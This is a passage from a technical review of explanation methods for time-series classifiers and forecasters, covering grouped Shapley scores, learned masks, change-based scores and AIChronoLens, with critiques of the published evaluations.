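- The sliding version makes two players for each variable, the readings inside a window and those outside it. It then moves the window along, and averages the scores of all the windows that contain a given step.
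- The dynamic version starts with each variable's whole history as one window. It splits a window in half if its score exceeds a threshold, computes all the scores again, and continues until no score exceeds the threshold or there are too many windows.

Nayebi and colleagues tested these on classifiers for brain-injury and critical-care patients. For series of 120 hourly steps, using ten-step windows cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP, the usual sampling version of SHAP.

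The dynamic version adds detail only where scores are high, so it can miss opposite effects that cancel out within a window. With a threshold of 2 in the electricity example, it would split the demand window, which scores +8 for the first hour, but leave the temperature window at +1 and miss the +3, −3 and +1 inside it. This may matter little, because credit is often divided arbitrarily between neighbouring lags. A bigger problem is that the published algorithm compares the signed score with the threshold, so it would never split a window with a large negative score.

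Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP* (2025), simplify the sliding version for models that read a single variable. With x as the whole series, they score a window w as

φ(w) = ½ × [ f(x) − f(x without w) + f(w alone) − f(baseline) ]

This score is the window's exact Shapley value in a game with two players, the window and everything else. It is also the average of the pure effect and the full effect in Langbein and colleagues' framework. Each time step then gets the average score of the windows that contain it, divided by the window length.

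Each window's score is exact, but the scores don't have to add up to the output. In the model that needs a, b and c, a window around any one of them scores 1/2, so the three scores add up to 1½.

A second variant, TSHAP ROI, identifies regions of interest. It keeps the windows whose absolute scores exceed 10% of the largest absolute score, merges neighbouring ones into regions, and computes a new score for each region.

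To check the scores against a known answer, Le Nguyen and Ifrim wrote a rule by hand that counts the cycles in two wave segments and adds up their frequencies. They explained the rule both as a regression model that outputs the sum and as a yes-or-no test of whether the sum exceeds 60. In the yes-or-no version, 49% of the steps that the sliding windows marked as relevant were correct, because windows that overlap a wave's edge spread credit beyond it. TSHAP ROI raised this to 95%, but the share of relevant steps found fell from 98% to 78%. Both variants together took 6 seconds, compared with 534 for stationary WindowSHAP. With the sum as the output and a reference value of zero, dynamic WindowSHAP scored 0.876 on a measure that combines the two shares, compared with 0.851 for TSHAP ROI.

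Across five real classification datasets, sliding-window TSHAP had the best average faithfulness, 0.213, against 0.194 for sliding WindowSHAP. On spectrometer readings of wine, however, TSHAP scored only 0.059, while random importance scores got 0.154, so small differences between methods mean little here.

Grouping also doesn't solve the problem of what to substitute for removed readings. Le Nguyen and Ifrim gave an all-zero series to classifiers trained on 49 datasets, and in 42 cases the classifier predicted a class with more than 95% confidence, so zeros were clearly not neutral for these models. In the yes-or-no test, the similarity between TSHAP's scores and the right answer was −0.17 with zeros as the substitute and 0.91 with substitutes from the training data.

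### Segments found in the data

A fixed window can cut a pattern in two or combine it with unrelated readings. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) therefore derives segment boundaries from the series itself, then applies LIME with one coefficient for each segment instead of each reading.

One way to find segments is the slope method, which compares each short stretch of the series with its closest match elsewhere in the series and places boundaries where the distance to that match changes abruptly. Another is the SAX method, which divides the range of values into bands, labels each reading with its band, and treats each run of identical labels as a segment. It adds bands until there are about as many segments as the user wants.

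Unlike most work on grouping, the method from Schlegel and colleagues was tested on forecasting models, for air quality and road traffic. They replaced the highest-scored readings with zeros and divided the resulting increase in forecast error by the increase from changing random readings. A ratio above 1 means the method did better than random selection.

Equal segments did well with 24 input steps, and slope segments did well with 72. On the traffic data, slope segments scored 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one, but only 0.18 for a plain feed-forward network, which also forecast much less accurately. Segments that grow longer towards the present scored below 1 for all three networks. They give the least detail about the latest readings, even though forecasting often requires the most detail there.

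### Blocks of related variables

TS-MULE draws boundaries along the time axis only. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, group the variables as well:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of variables depends on each other in the training data, including nonlinear dependence, and cluster the variables into groups.
2. For each group, search the input window for the point where the distribution of the readings changes most. Split there if the change is statistically significant, and repeat within each part.
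3. Treat each group of variables within each time segment as one player. Estimate its Shapley value from random orders, with absent readings replaced by the variable's average.

On data from an electricity transformer, this reduced 672 input values to about 24 players. On heart recordings with 12 variables, it reduced 12,000 values to about 32. The figure of 672 corresponds to 96 time steps of seven variables, but the paper's settings list 128 steps. The paper seems to have swapped the lengths for the transformer dataset and another one.

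Kim and Park tested the methods on two classifiers and two forecasting models, one predicting the transformer's load an hour ahead and the other predicting the next day's return on the S&P 500 share index. They replaced the readings each method ranked highest with averages, a few at a time, and measured how fast the error grew. GroupSegment-SHAP scored highest on all four tasks. For the transformer's load, it scored 26.5, compared with 24.4 for TSHAP, 17.3 for WindowSHAP and 14.9 for TimeSHAP. It took about half a second per forecast, similar to TSHAP, while TimeSHAP took two seconds.

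A further test on the transformer data separated the two kinds of grouping:

| Variables | Time segments | Score | Average number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by dependence | Split where the data change | 25.86 | 23.84 |
| Grouped by dependence | Equal lengths | 23.25 | 23.84 |
| Separate | Split where the data change | 18.15 | 41.41 |
| Separate | Equal lengths | 20.79 | 41.41 |

Grouping the variables improved the explanation with either kind of segment. Segment boundaries taken from the data improved it only when the variables were grouped; otherwise they made it worse. The test replaces deleted readings with the same averages that the method uses for absent players, so it measures faithfulness only under that kind of removal.

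The groups can be odd. For the S&P 500, the algorithm put the day's opening, lowest and closing prices together but left the highest price in a group of its own, a split that few traders would choose. Kim and Park compared one volatile day with one calm day and concluded that the model relied on different information on each. They write that the influence of the moving averages weakened on the calm day, but their score was −0.008, compared with −0.009 on the volatile day, and still ranked first. Two days are also too few to show a change of regime.

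### GRAIL: named regions and generated replacements

The units in all these methods are still stretches of data, which a reader has to interpret. A cardiologist reads a heartbeat as a P wave (the upper chambers activate), a QRS complex (the sharp spike as the lower chambers activate) and a T wave (the lower chambers recover). Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, use such named regions as groups and generate a realistic replacement for each absent one. The method works as follows:

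1. Divide the series into regions, with boundaries from experts, from changes in the signal or from a trained selector.
2. Describe each region by a few readable features. The default set is its average level, its slope, the size of its remaining variation, and the height and position of its main peak.
3. To remove a feature, draw a new value for it from reference data, by default from cases labelled normal. Then generate a new version of the region from its features, and make it join smoothly with its neighbours. The generator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves.
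4. Run the classifier on the result. The payoff v(S) is the average output over random draws, measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class.
5. Compute Owen values, with the features grouped by region. The features' scores add up to the region's score, and the regions' scores add up to the change in output.

The method estimates the Owen values from 128 random orders. It uses the same random draws before and after a feature joins, so the difference comes from the feature, not from the draws. In one test on artificial data, the remaining sampling error was about 14% of the average score.

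#### The residual

A handful of features can't reproduce a real heartbeat perfectly. Even with every feature present, the generated series differs slightly from the original, and so may the classifier's output. Menadjiev and colleagues call the gap the residual:

ρ = f(x) − v(N)

Here N is the set of all players. A large residual indicates that the readable features have missed something the classifier uses. This is a good practice that other methods could copy.

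The main experiments, however, add one more player to each region to restore whatever the features missed. This makes the residual zero, so the scores add up exactly, but the unexplained part is now credited to a player with no readable meaning. On FordA, the engine-sensor dataset, the readable features received just 18% of the total credit under the default generator, so the explanation shows which region mattered but little about why. A rougher generator raised the readable features' share to about half.

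#### Results under both kinds of removal

Menadjiev and colleagues tested GRAIL on classifiers for six datasets. They removed one region at a time and measured how well the size of the model's response matched the ranking of the scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The on-manifold test replaced the region using GRAIL's own generator, which was meant to keep the series realistic. The off-manifold test spliced in a cruder substitute. The table compares GRAIL, using supplied regions, with the best of 12 other methods in each test.

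| Dataset | On-manifold: GRAIL | On-manifold: best other | Off-manifold: GRAIL | Off-manifold: best other | Methods ahead of GRAIL off-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 | 12 |
| Artificial series with fixed variables | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 | 10 |
| ECG (heartbeats) | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 | 8 |
| LUDB (heartbeats with age and sex) | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 | 3 |
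| FordA (engine sensor) | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 | 12 |
| Wafer (chip manufacturing) | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 | 10 |

GRAIL beats every other method on-manifold but doesn't come first on any dataset off-manifold. Yet the paper's summary of results reads, "the exact game still wins on real data under the comparators' own operator". The ECG figures don't support this. Off-manifold, Dynamic WindowSHAP scored 0.517, KernelSHAP 0.478 and TimeSHAP 0.440, all well above GRAIL's 0.374.

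The paper's detailed discussion compares GRAIL with only two methods off-manifold. GRAIL is slightly behind C-SHAP (0.402), which uses concepts such as trend as players, and slightly ahead of GroupSegment-SHAP (0.335). The comparison with GroupSegment-SHAP is hardly fair, because that method gains most from grouping variables and the ECG series have only one. The paper's conclusion more cautiously describes GRAIL's off-manifold performance on the ECG data as almost equal to that of the other methods.

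The on-manifold lead is hard to interpret too. Menadjiev and colleagues rightly warn that a test favours methods that remove evidence the same way the test does. This applies equally to their own test, which uses GRAIL's generator. When they replaced the Gaussian process with two neural generators on artificial data, GRAIL's on-manifold score fell from 0.662 to 0.610 and 0.430, while its off-manifold score rose from −0.092 to 0.335 and 0.439, though the last generator ran with a much smaller sampling budget. They also found that the Gaussian process gives inaccurate uncertainty estimates and fits the first artificial dataset worst, and GRAIL's on-manifold lead is largest on that dataset. The test would be more informative with a third kind of replacement that no method uses for its explanations.

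#### Age and sex on the same scale

Many medical models also take inputs that don't change over time, such as age and sex. GRAIL treats each of these as a separate player, so their scores are in the same log-odds units as those of the heartbeat's regions. Menadjiev and colleagues tried this on 40 heartbeats with a classifier for left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. The mean absolute score was 1.66 for age, 1.43 for the QRS complex and 0.24 for sex. Age ranked highest for 62.5% of the heartbeats.

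Two checks support these scores. Replacing only the patient's age with a typical value changed the output by 1.15 on average, close to age's mean signed score of 1.27. In artificial data where each variable's role was known, a variable that directly revealed the answer scored 0.50, a less direct but still informative one scored 0.39, and an irrelevant one scored 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero given its margin of error.

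A heatmap of the signal alone would not have shown that the classifier depends on age. This dependence may be reasonable, because the condition does become more common with age. Judging that takes a doctor, who can now see the dependence.

The scores also add up across leads, which are recordings of the same heartbeat from different positions on the body. With three leads, V1 received the most credit and lead II the least. This agrees with a standard clinical rule for the condition, which uses V1 but not lead II. Using three leads instead of one raised the on-manifold score from 0.659 to 0.735 but increased the time per explanation from 2.4 to 94.4 seconds. A faster version trains a network to predict the scores directly. On the ECG data with one lead, it took 0.035 seconds instead of 12.6 and scored 0.776 on-manifold.

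Nobody has yet shown that GRAIL works for forecasting models. For electricity demand, the regions might be a morning peak, a weekend or a cold spell, and the generator would have to turn a holiday into a plausible working day. Each of the H forecast steps would also need its own set of scores. Menadjiev and colleagues haven't tested whether doctors find the explanations useful, but they name this as their next step.

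### Who should draw the boundaries?

A group's score can't reveal a pattern smaller than the group, so the choice of boundaries limits what an explanation can show. The boundaries can also change which parts of the input look important. In 40 abnormal heartbeats that Menadjiev and colleagues examined, the QRS complex scored +5.07 on average and the background between the waves scored +3.42, about two thirds as much. The background looks less important when split into its six separate stretches, because the highest-scoring one gets only 0.89.

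One option is to let experts draw the boundaries, as in ShaTS and the main version of GRAIL. The scores then apply to parts of the input that people can name and check. On the ECG data, GRAIL's on-manifold score was 0.828 with expert regions and 0.496 with regions it found itself. Ten of the 12 other methods scored higher than 0.496, though they had the benefit of the expert regions. However, experts can only mark what they already know, and a network may have learned to use something else. Few forecasting datasets have such annotations.

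Segment boundaries can be computed from the signal without an expert, but the resulting segments are often no better than segments of equal length. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways to segment a series, using four classifiers and five datasets. The number of segments mattered more than the segmentation method, and equal-length segments did better than most of the elaborate alternatives. This result isn't surprising, because a signal can change sharply at a point the model ignores.

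They also found that dividing a segment's score by its length before ranking individual readings usually helps. Otherwise, all hundred readings in a segment that scores 10 rank above all five readings in a segment that scores 5. Papadeas and colleagues present this step as new, but WindowSHAP and TSHAP already include it.

GRAIL's results suggest that the placement of segment boundaries can matter a great deal when absent segments are replaced in other ways. On the LUDB heartbeats, a trained selector chose regions that gave an on-manifold score of 0.34. Moving the regions' boundaries to nearby points where the signal divides more cleanly raised the score to 0.73. The two findings are compatible because Papadeas and colleagues replaced absent segments with zeros or averages, which works equally well or badly wherever a segment ends. GRAIL has to generate a realistic region from a few features,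 which is much harder if the region ends in the middle of a wave.

The third source of boundaries is the model. Dynamic WindowSHAP splits windows with high scores, TSHAP ROI joins them, and GRAIL's selector learns which parts of the signal the classifier needs. Of the three sources, this one comes closest to the purpose of an explanation. But Dynamic WindowSHAP and TSHAP ROI draw their boundaries from the same kind of scores as the final ones they report, so an unsuitable substitute value can distort both.

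Analysts can check any of these choices by moving the boundaries a few steps and computing the scores again. If the most important segment changes, the ranking depends on the boundaries. SHAPformer groups hourly electricity demand into whole days, which is a natural choice. However, an operator can't tell from a single score for all of yesterday whether the network relied on the morning peak or the evening one. To find out, the operator would have to split the day and evaluate the extra coalitions.

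## Learning a small mask of important inputs

Another way to shorten an explanation is to search for the few readings that are enough to reproduce the network's forecast. The result is a mask, a table of C × L numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps a reading and 0 replaces it. One mask can cover all the forecast steps, so the wind-power network would need 336 numbers per forecast instead of 8,064. If most are 0, the reader has only a few cells to look at.

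### What the search minimises

Let x be the readings, m the mask and r the replacement values. The network runs on the altered series

x̃ = m × x + (1 − m) × r

and the search adjusts m, by gradient descent, to minimise

E( f(x̃), f(x) ) + λ₁ Σ m(j, c) + λ₂ Σ | m(j + 1, c) − m(j, c) |

Here j is the lag, c is the variable, and both sums cover the whole table. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

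- The first term matches the output. For a forecaster, E can be the squared difference between the two forecasts. It is the only term that involves the network.
- The second term keeps the mask small, so there are fewer cells to read.
- The third term penalises jumps from one lag to the next. It joins the kept cells into runs, so the reader sees "the last six hours of demand" instead of six scattered hours.

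The second and third terms make the mask easier to read whether or not the network uses a simple pattern of inputs. Suppose a network uses two readings of one variable and ignores the g readings between them. A mask that keeps only those two readings has four jumps. Filling the gap with 1s removes two jumps and adds g cells to the mask, so the search fills it whenever gλ₁ is less than 2λ₂. With equal weights, a single ignored reading between two useful ones therefore gets a 1.

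The size term can also make the mask leave out inputs that the network uses. In the electricity example, the scores for the first hour are +6, +2 and 0 for demand and +3, −3 and +1 for temperature. Keeping only the latest demand and the latest temperature gives 100 + 6 + 3 = 109, the original forecast. This mask omits three readings that affect the forecast, because their effects (+2, −3 and +1) add up to zero. A mask of zeros and ones that has to match both hours exactly must keep all six readings, so matching several forecast steps constrains a mask more than matching one.

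Most masks carry no sign either, so the latest temperature would get a 1 for both hours despite its opposite effects.

Researchers developed most of the methods below between 2020 and 2024, and a 2025 comparison reversed some of their earlier rankings.

### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted masks from image classification. Their method, Dynamask, works as follows:

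1. Choose a replacement for each reading: an average of nearby readings, an average of past readings only, or a blur that gets stronger as the mask value falls.
2. Choose the share of cells to keep. A penalty compares the sorted mask values with a list of zeros and ones that has this share of ones, which also pushes the values towards 0 or 1.
3. Add the smoothness term if it suits the case. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe it as either a prior belief or a user's preference.
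4. Fit the mask by gradient descent.
5. Find the smallest share for which the output error stays below a chosen tolerance.

They first tested Dynamask on a function they had written, so they knew which inputs mattered. The function took 50 variables over 50 time steps and, at certain steps, returned the sum of the squares of certain variables. Averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, Dynamask's precision (the share of marked cells that were relevant) was 0.99. Its recall (the share of relevant cells that it marked) was 0.58 when few variables mattered and 0.68 when few time steps did. Simple occlusion had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.14.

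The difference in recall overstates the mask's advantage. Recall is averaged over cut-offs, so a method gets perfect recall only if it scores every relevant cell near 1. But a cell whose value is close to zero adds almost nothing to a sum of squares, so it should get a low score.

In a second test, which used a classifier, a hidden state determined which of two variables set the label at each step, so exactly a third of the cells mattered. Dynamask marked 32% of the cells as important, and integrated gradients marked 87%. The size term therefore settled close to the right value without that value being supplied in advance.

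The choice of replacement limits what Dynamask can find. In the electricity example, the temperature was 22 °C at all three lags, so any average of nearby readings is also 22 °C. Replacing the temperatures with this average changes nothing, so the size term sets their mask values to 0 however strongly the network responds to warmth. The mask shows where departures from the local average matter, so the operator can't use it to answer the question about the warm weather.

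### ExtremalMask

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objected to local averages for a related reason. If a series has regular spikes, averaging one of them away creates an irregularity, and the network may react to that. His method, ExtremalMask, trains a second network to produce the replacements r(x) along with the mask. It minimises

E( f(x̃), f(x) ) + λ₁ Σ |m| + λ₂ Σ |r(x)|

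The last term pulls the replacements towards zero. Without it, the second network could copy the original readings, and an empty mask would match the output perfectly. There is no smoothness term.

On data of the hidden-state kind, ExtremalMask had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.78. Dynamask had 0.71 and 0.76 in Enguehard's rerun, which corrected faults in the original code. He also varied the weight on mask size, with λ₂ fixed at 1:

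| λ₁ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The right answer was the same in each row, yet the masks were very different. Enguehard could see that 1 was a good weight because he knew which cells mattered, which an engineer with a real forecaster doesn't know.

He also explained a classifier that predicts deaths in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care records in MIMIC-III, a public dataset from Boston. Replacing the 20% of readings ranked most important with zeros left 94.3% of predictions unchanged when ExtremalMask ranked them and 97.5% when Dynamask did. But a version of ExtremalMask that always used zero as the replacement reached 95.1%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning the replacements. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) criticises the learned replacements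 for being close to zero and proposes ContraLSP, which trains them to resemble real data.

On average, the masks highlighted the latest hours. When Enguehard removed the last 12 hours of readings, the classifier predicted survival for every patient it had previously predicted would die, while removing early readings made little difference. This is better evidence for the masks because it does not rely on the objective used to learn them. Yadav and Subbian's preference for Dynamask and ExtremalMask in intensive care has weaker support, since they judged the maps by eye and both methods are designed to favour tidy maps.

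### Series Saliency for forecasting

Pan, Hu and Zhu (2020), in *Series Saliency*, applied masks to forecasters. In their version, a mask value of 1 means that the method replaces the reading. It has two stages. The first trains the forecaster and a mask together, on series partly replaced with noise or a blur. The second freezes the forecaster and searches for a mask that makes one forecast as bad as possible while replacing little:

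−(forecast error) + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × roughness

The second stage measures error against the actual outcome, so it can explain a forecast only after the outcome is known. The first stage often made forecasts more accurate. For example, the relative error of a transformer that forecast stock indices three days ahead fell from 0.147 to 0.120. But the method explains a forecaster trained with this first stage, not one already in use.

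Roughness here includes jumps between neighbouring variables as well as between neighbouring lags. Counting jumps between variables makes sense only if the order of the variables is meaningful, as with stations along a line. For other data, Pan and colleagues count only the jumps between lags, and afterwards rearrange the rows so that similar ones are adjacent.

They tested the method on a linear model that used only the last 50 of 300 hours of electricity readings. The map differed between variables in those 50 hours and was uniform before them, as it should be. This is a rare test on a forecaster whose workings are known, though they judged the map by eye. The correct answer for the other maps is unknown.

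### Scoring the change in a prediction

A different approach is to ask how much each new reading changed the prediction. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, propose a score called FIT for models that update a predicted probability distribution at every time step:

score = KL( p_now ‖ p_before ) − KL( p_now ‖ p_partial )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. p_now is the prediction with all the newest readings, and p_before is the prediction without them. p_partial is the prediction with only the new reading being scored, while a generator fills in the other new readings with plausible values. The score measures how much of the shift from p_before to p_now that one reading can explain by itself.

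Suppose the electricity forecaster predicts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 megawatts, and the generator fills in baseline values. KL is then the squared difference between the two means, divided by 2 × 3² = 18. In the first hour, the newest demand and temperature readings raise the mean by 6 and 3, so their scores are (81 − 9)/18 = 4 and (81 − 36)/18 = 2.5. In the second hour, they change the mean by +3 and −3, which cancel out, so each scores (0 − 9)/18 = −0.5. A negative score means that using the reading alone approximates the final prediction worse than using neither reading, whether the reading raised or lowered the forecast.

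FIT counts only immediate effects. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, extended the idea to delayed ones with WinIT. For a reading at time a and a prediction at time b, the score is

I(a, b) = i(a to b) − i(a + 1 to b)

where i is the change in the prediction when generated values replace all of that variable's readings in the interval. Hiding a single reading isn't enough, because the readings after it often reveal what it was. Subtracting the second interval isolates what the reading at time a added. WinIT then averages the scores over a window of later predictions.

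The difference matters when inputs have delayed effects. In one artificial dataset, the label changed as soon as a spike appeared, and in another it changed two steps later. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which equal 1 when every relevant cell ranks above every irrelevant one.

| Method | Immediate effect | Effect two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
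| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |

WinIT also did best on MIMIC-III. Removing the 5% of readings it ranked highest lowered the classifier's accuracy measure by 0.098, compared with 0.068 for Dynamask. All of these tests used classifiers. I(a, b) is useful for a forecaster because it keeps the reading's time separate from the predicted time, but averaging over the window loses that separation.

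### TimeX and its successors

Dynamask and ExtremalMask search for a new mask for each series. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one network, TimeX, to produce masks for any series from a classifier's dataset. TimeX outputs the probability of keeping each reading. Penalties pull these probabilities towards a chosen rate and neighbouring ones towards each other. A copy of the classifier is trained on the masked series. Its predictions have to agree with the original's, and series that the original treats as similar have to stay similar in the copy.

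Queen and colleagues argue that masks should contain only zeros and ones. Suppose a prediction depends on the first of two readings being larger, and the readings are 10 and 6. Multiplying them by mask values of 0.7 and 0.9 gives 7 and 5.4. The first is still larger, so the prediction doesn't change, but the second has the higher mask value and so appears more important.

The copy is the weak point, because a mask that suits it may not suit the original classifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *TimeX++* that the copy can learn to infer the class from the mask alone, for example when the mask keeps large values for one class and small values for the other. In their method, a generator turns the mask and the series into a complete, realistic series and passes it to the original classifier. On heartbeat data, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.660 for TimeX++ and 0.472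 for TimeX. On four artificial datasets, TimeX++ beat TimeX by 0.06 to 0.13.

However, the generator receives the entire original series, including the readings that the mask discards. It can pass on information from those readings, so a matching output doesn't prove that the kept ones were enough. To discourage this, a penalty applies when the generated series differs from a plainly masked one. When Liu and colleagues removed that penalty, the heartbeat score fell sharply to 0.152. *TimeSAE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that TimeX++ beat TimeX on energy data by no more than the margins of error.

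*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026; latest version August 2026) uses one objective to find both masks and counterfactuals that change the predicted class. The mask serves as an information bottleneck, a summary that keeps as little as possible of the input and as much as possible of what determines the output. The counterfactual may change only the readings inside the mask.

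The mask results are the same as in 2024, so the new evidence is about the counterfactuals. On heartbeats, changing about 8% of the readings moved 85% of the series to a chosen class. A rival method, CONFETTI, succeeded for 98% but changed 29% of the readings. TimeX++ made much larger changes, with a distance of 0.77 from the original compared with 0.20.

Zheng and colleagues say that the counterfactuals verify the masks causally. If changing the readings in a mask changes the predicted class, the classifier does respond to those readings. But large enough changes to other readings might also have changed the class, so the test needs a comparison with random masks of the same size. The test also doesn't show that the classifier ignores everything outside the mask.

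### TIMING and effects that cancel

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that a common test has favoured the wrong methods. The test removes all the top-ranked readings at once and measures the change in the output. In the first hour of the electricity example, the three largest scores in absolute size are +6, +3 and −3. Removing those readings together changes the forecast by only 6, because +3 and −3 cancel. A ranking that puts positive scores first removes +6, +3 and +2 and changes the forecast by 11, even though it leaves out the −3 reading, which has more influence than the +2 reading.

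Their alternative removes readings one at a time and adds up the absolute changes. The first ranking then gets 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 and the second gets 11. The table shows the results of both tests on the MIMIC-III mortality classifier. Lower is better in the first column, and higher is better in the second.

| Method | Predictions unchanged, top 10% removed together | Total change, top 50 removed one by one |
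|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked with signs | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

Integrated gradients beat all three mask methods in the second column, and also in the first when ranked with signs. Part of the gap reflects different aims. A mask method looks for readings that together are enough for the prediction, and removing one of them may change little if a neighbouring lag holds the same information. Jang and colleagues warn that the new test can also overrate a method whose ranking alternates between positive and negative effects. Still, a total change of 0.013 after removing the fifty supposedly most important readings is very small. The August 2026 comparison of TimeX++ left out TIMING, ExtremalMask and ContraLSP.

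TIMING modifies integrated gradients. The ordinary method scales the whole series up from zero, so the relations between readings never change, and the early, scaled-down versions may not resemble real data. TIMING scales only randomly chosen segments and leaves the rest at their real values. It draws new segments at each point along the path, so it takes about as much computation as the original. Its advantage over integrated gradients in the table, 0.366 against 0.342, is about the size of the margin of error.

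The scores keep their signs but may no longer add up to the output. In the earlier example of x₁ · x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, x₁ scores 1 if TIMING scales only x₁, and ½ if it scales both inputs. If these cases are equally likely, x₁ averages ¾. So does x₂, by the same calculation, and the total is 1½ instead of 1. TIMING also doesn't shorten the table.

### Does a clean mask mean simple evidence?

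Defenders of masks can reply that the objective includes the network's output, and that masks find the right cells when researchers know the answer. Matching the output shows that the kept readings are enough when the others are replaced in a particular way. It doesn't show that the network used only those readings, as the two-reading mask for 109 megawatts illustrates.

Known answers help less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues removed parts of the TimeX++ objective one at a time and tested the masks on heartbeats, where the right answer was the QRS complex:

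| Version of TimeX++ | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.660 |
| Without output matching | 0.621 |
| Without smoothness | 0.607 |

Removing the output-matching term reduced performance less than removing the smoothness term. In the published objective, no other term involves the classifier, so the version without it (second row) should produce the same masks for any classifier, even an untrained one. That version still outperformed every rival method in the comparison. The QRS complex is a compact, conspicuous spike that a method can find without using any information about the network, so a high score on this dataset is poor evidence of faithfulness.

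Scores also depend on which cells count as relevant. In the hidden-state data, Crabbé and van der Schaar counted one relevant cell at every time step, and integrated gradients scored 0.79. Tonekaboni and colleagues used similar data but counted only the moments when the state changed, and the same method scored 0.04. Some of that drop is automatic, because any ranking scores lower when fewer cells count. Ties also affect scores. Dynamask gives many cells the same value, which leaves few distinct points on its curve. Leung and colleagues found that its score on such data fell from 0.278 to 0.038 when they stopped interpolating between those points.

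The most convincing tests use a function that the researchers wrote or chose themselves, such as the sum of squares or the 50-hour linear model. The masks found relevant inputs in these tests, but the relevant inputs were few or close together, which is the pattern the objectives favour. A forecaster that uses every second lag would be a harder test, because the objective above, with equal weights on size and smoothness, gives a better score to a solid block than to the true pattern of alternating lags.

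Users can run a similar check on their own forecaster by refitting the mask without the smoothness term and with several weights on mask size. Cells that stay in every version are more credible than those that appear only when the smoothness term favors runs of adjacent cells. Reporting the output error with each mask is also important, because a five-cell mask whose output differs from the original forecast by 10 megawatts explains much less than one whose output differs by 1 megawatt.

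## Describing the scores by shapes, concepts and sentences

A mask that keeps the last six hours of demand shows which readings mattered, but not whether they mattered because of a peak, a steady rise or an unusually high level. Several methods try to provide this information. Some compare or group the scores after an attribution method has computed them. Others score properties such as trend instead of individual readings, or turn the scores into sentences.

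### Comparing the scores with the shape of the input

AIChronoLens, from Fernández Pérez and colleagues, responds to a problem they found in their own forecaster of mobile-network traffic, where similar score patterns came from very different traffic curves. The tool compares each set of scores with the shape of the curve behind it:

1. Compute a score for each reading in the window with SHAP or LRP, for one forecast step.
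2. Rescale the readings so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. Then build a matrix, known as a Gramian angular field, with one entry for each pair of readings. For rescaled readings a and b, the entry is a × b − √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²).
3. Compute the correlation between the list of scores and each row of the matrix. This gives one number between −1 and 1 for each reading.
4. Repeat this for every new forecast, place the results side by side as columns, and look for places where the pattern breaks.

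Suppose electricity demand rises from 100 to 105 to 110 megawatts, and the scores are 0, 2 and 6. The rescaled readings are −1, 0 and 1.

| Reading | Entry with 100 | Entry with 105 | Entry with 110 | Correlation of the row with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.98 |
| 105 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 110 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |

The correlation of 0.98 in the last row means that the scores are highest near the window's peak and lowest near its low point.

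The matrix doesn't record the direction or size of a movement. If demand falls from 110 to 100 instead, the rescaled readings are 1, 0 and −1, but every entry stays the same because reversing the signs of both a and b doesn't change the formula. A rise and a fall with the same scores therefore get identical correlations. Rescaling removes the size, so a rise from 10 to 11 gives the same matrix as a rise from 100 to 110. AIChronoLens can separate many windows that have similar scores, but it can't separate windows that have the same scores and differ only in the direction or size of the movement.

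The tool doesn't shorten the explanation either, since 20 scores become 20 correlations, so its value has to come from the patterns that form over time. In the traffic data, a change of trend produced a triangle of negative correlations followed by a triangle of positive ones. The forecasts were accurate when the triangles had sharp edges and had large errors when the edges were blurred. These errors occurred mostly because traffic had fallen abruptly and the network didn't predict where the fall would stop.

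Part of this signal comes from the traffic, not the network. Fernández Pérez and colleagues give an example of four successive windows in which the SHAP scores hardly change while the correlations change considerably, for instance when a new low point enters the window. They present this as something SHAP alone would miss, but if the scores are steady, the change must come from the matrix, which depends only on the readings. A new highest or lowest reading rescales the whole window and can alter almost every entry in the matrix.

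The correlations may still be useful as a warning of large errors. In a second dataset, the number of users connected to a base station in Madrid, the error was often large when the correlations changed sharply from one forecast to the next. In 65% of these cases the error changed sign, and the average error was 0.46, compared with 0.13 over the whole dataset. Errors that vary at random around zero would change sign about half the time, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the size of the errors. A simple check for sudden jumps in the input might give the same warning, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

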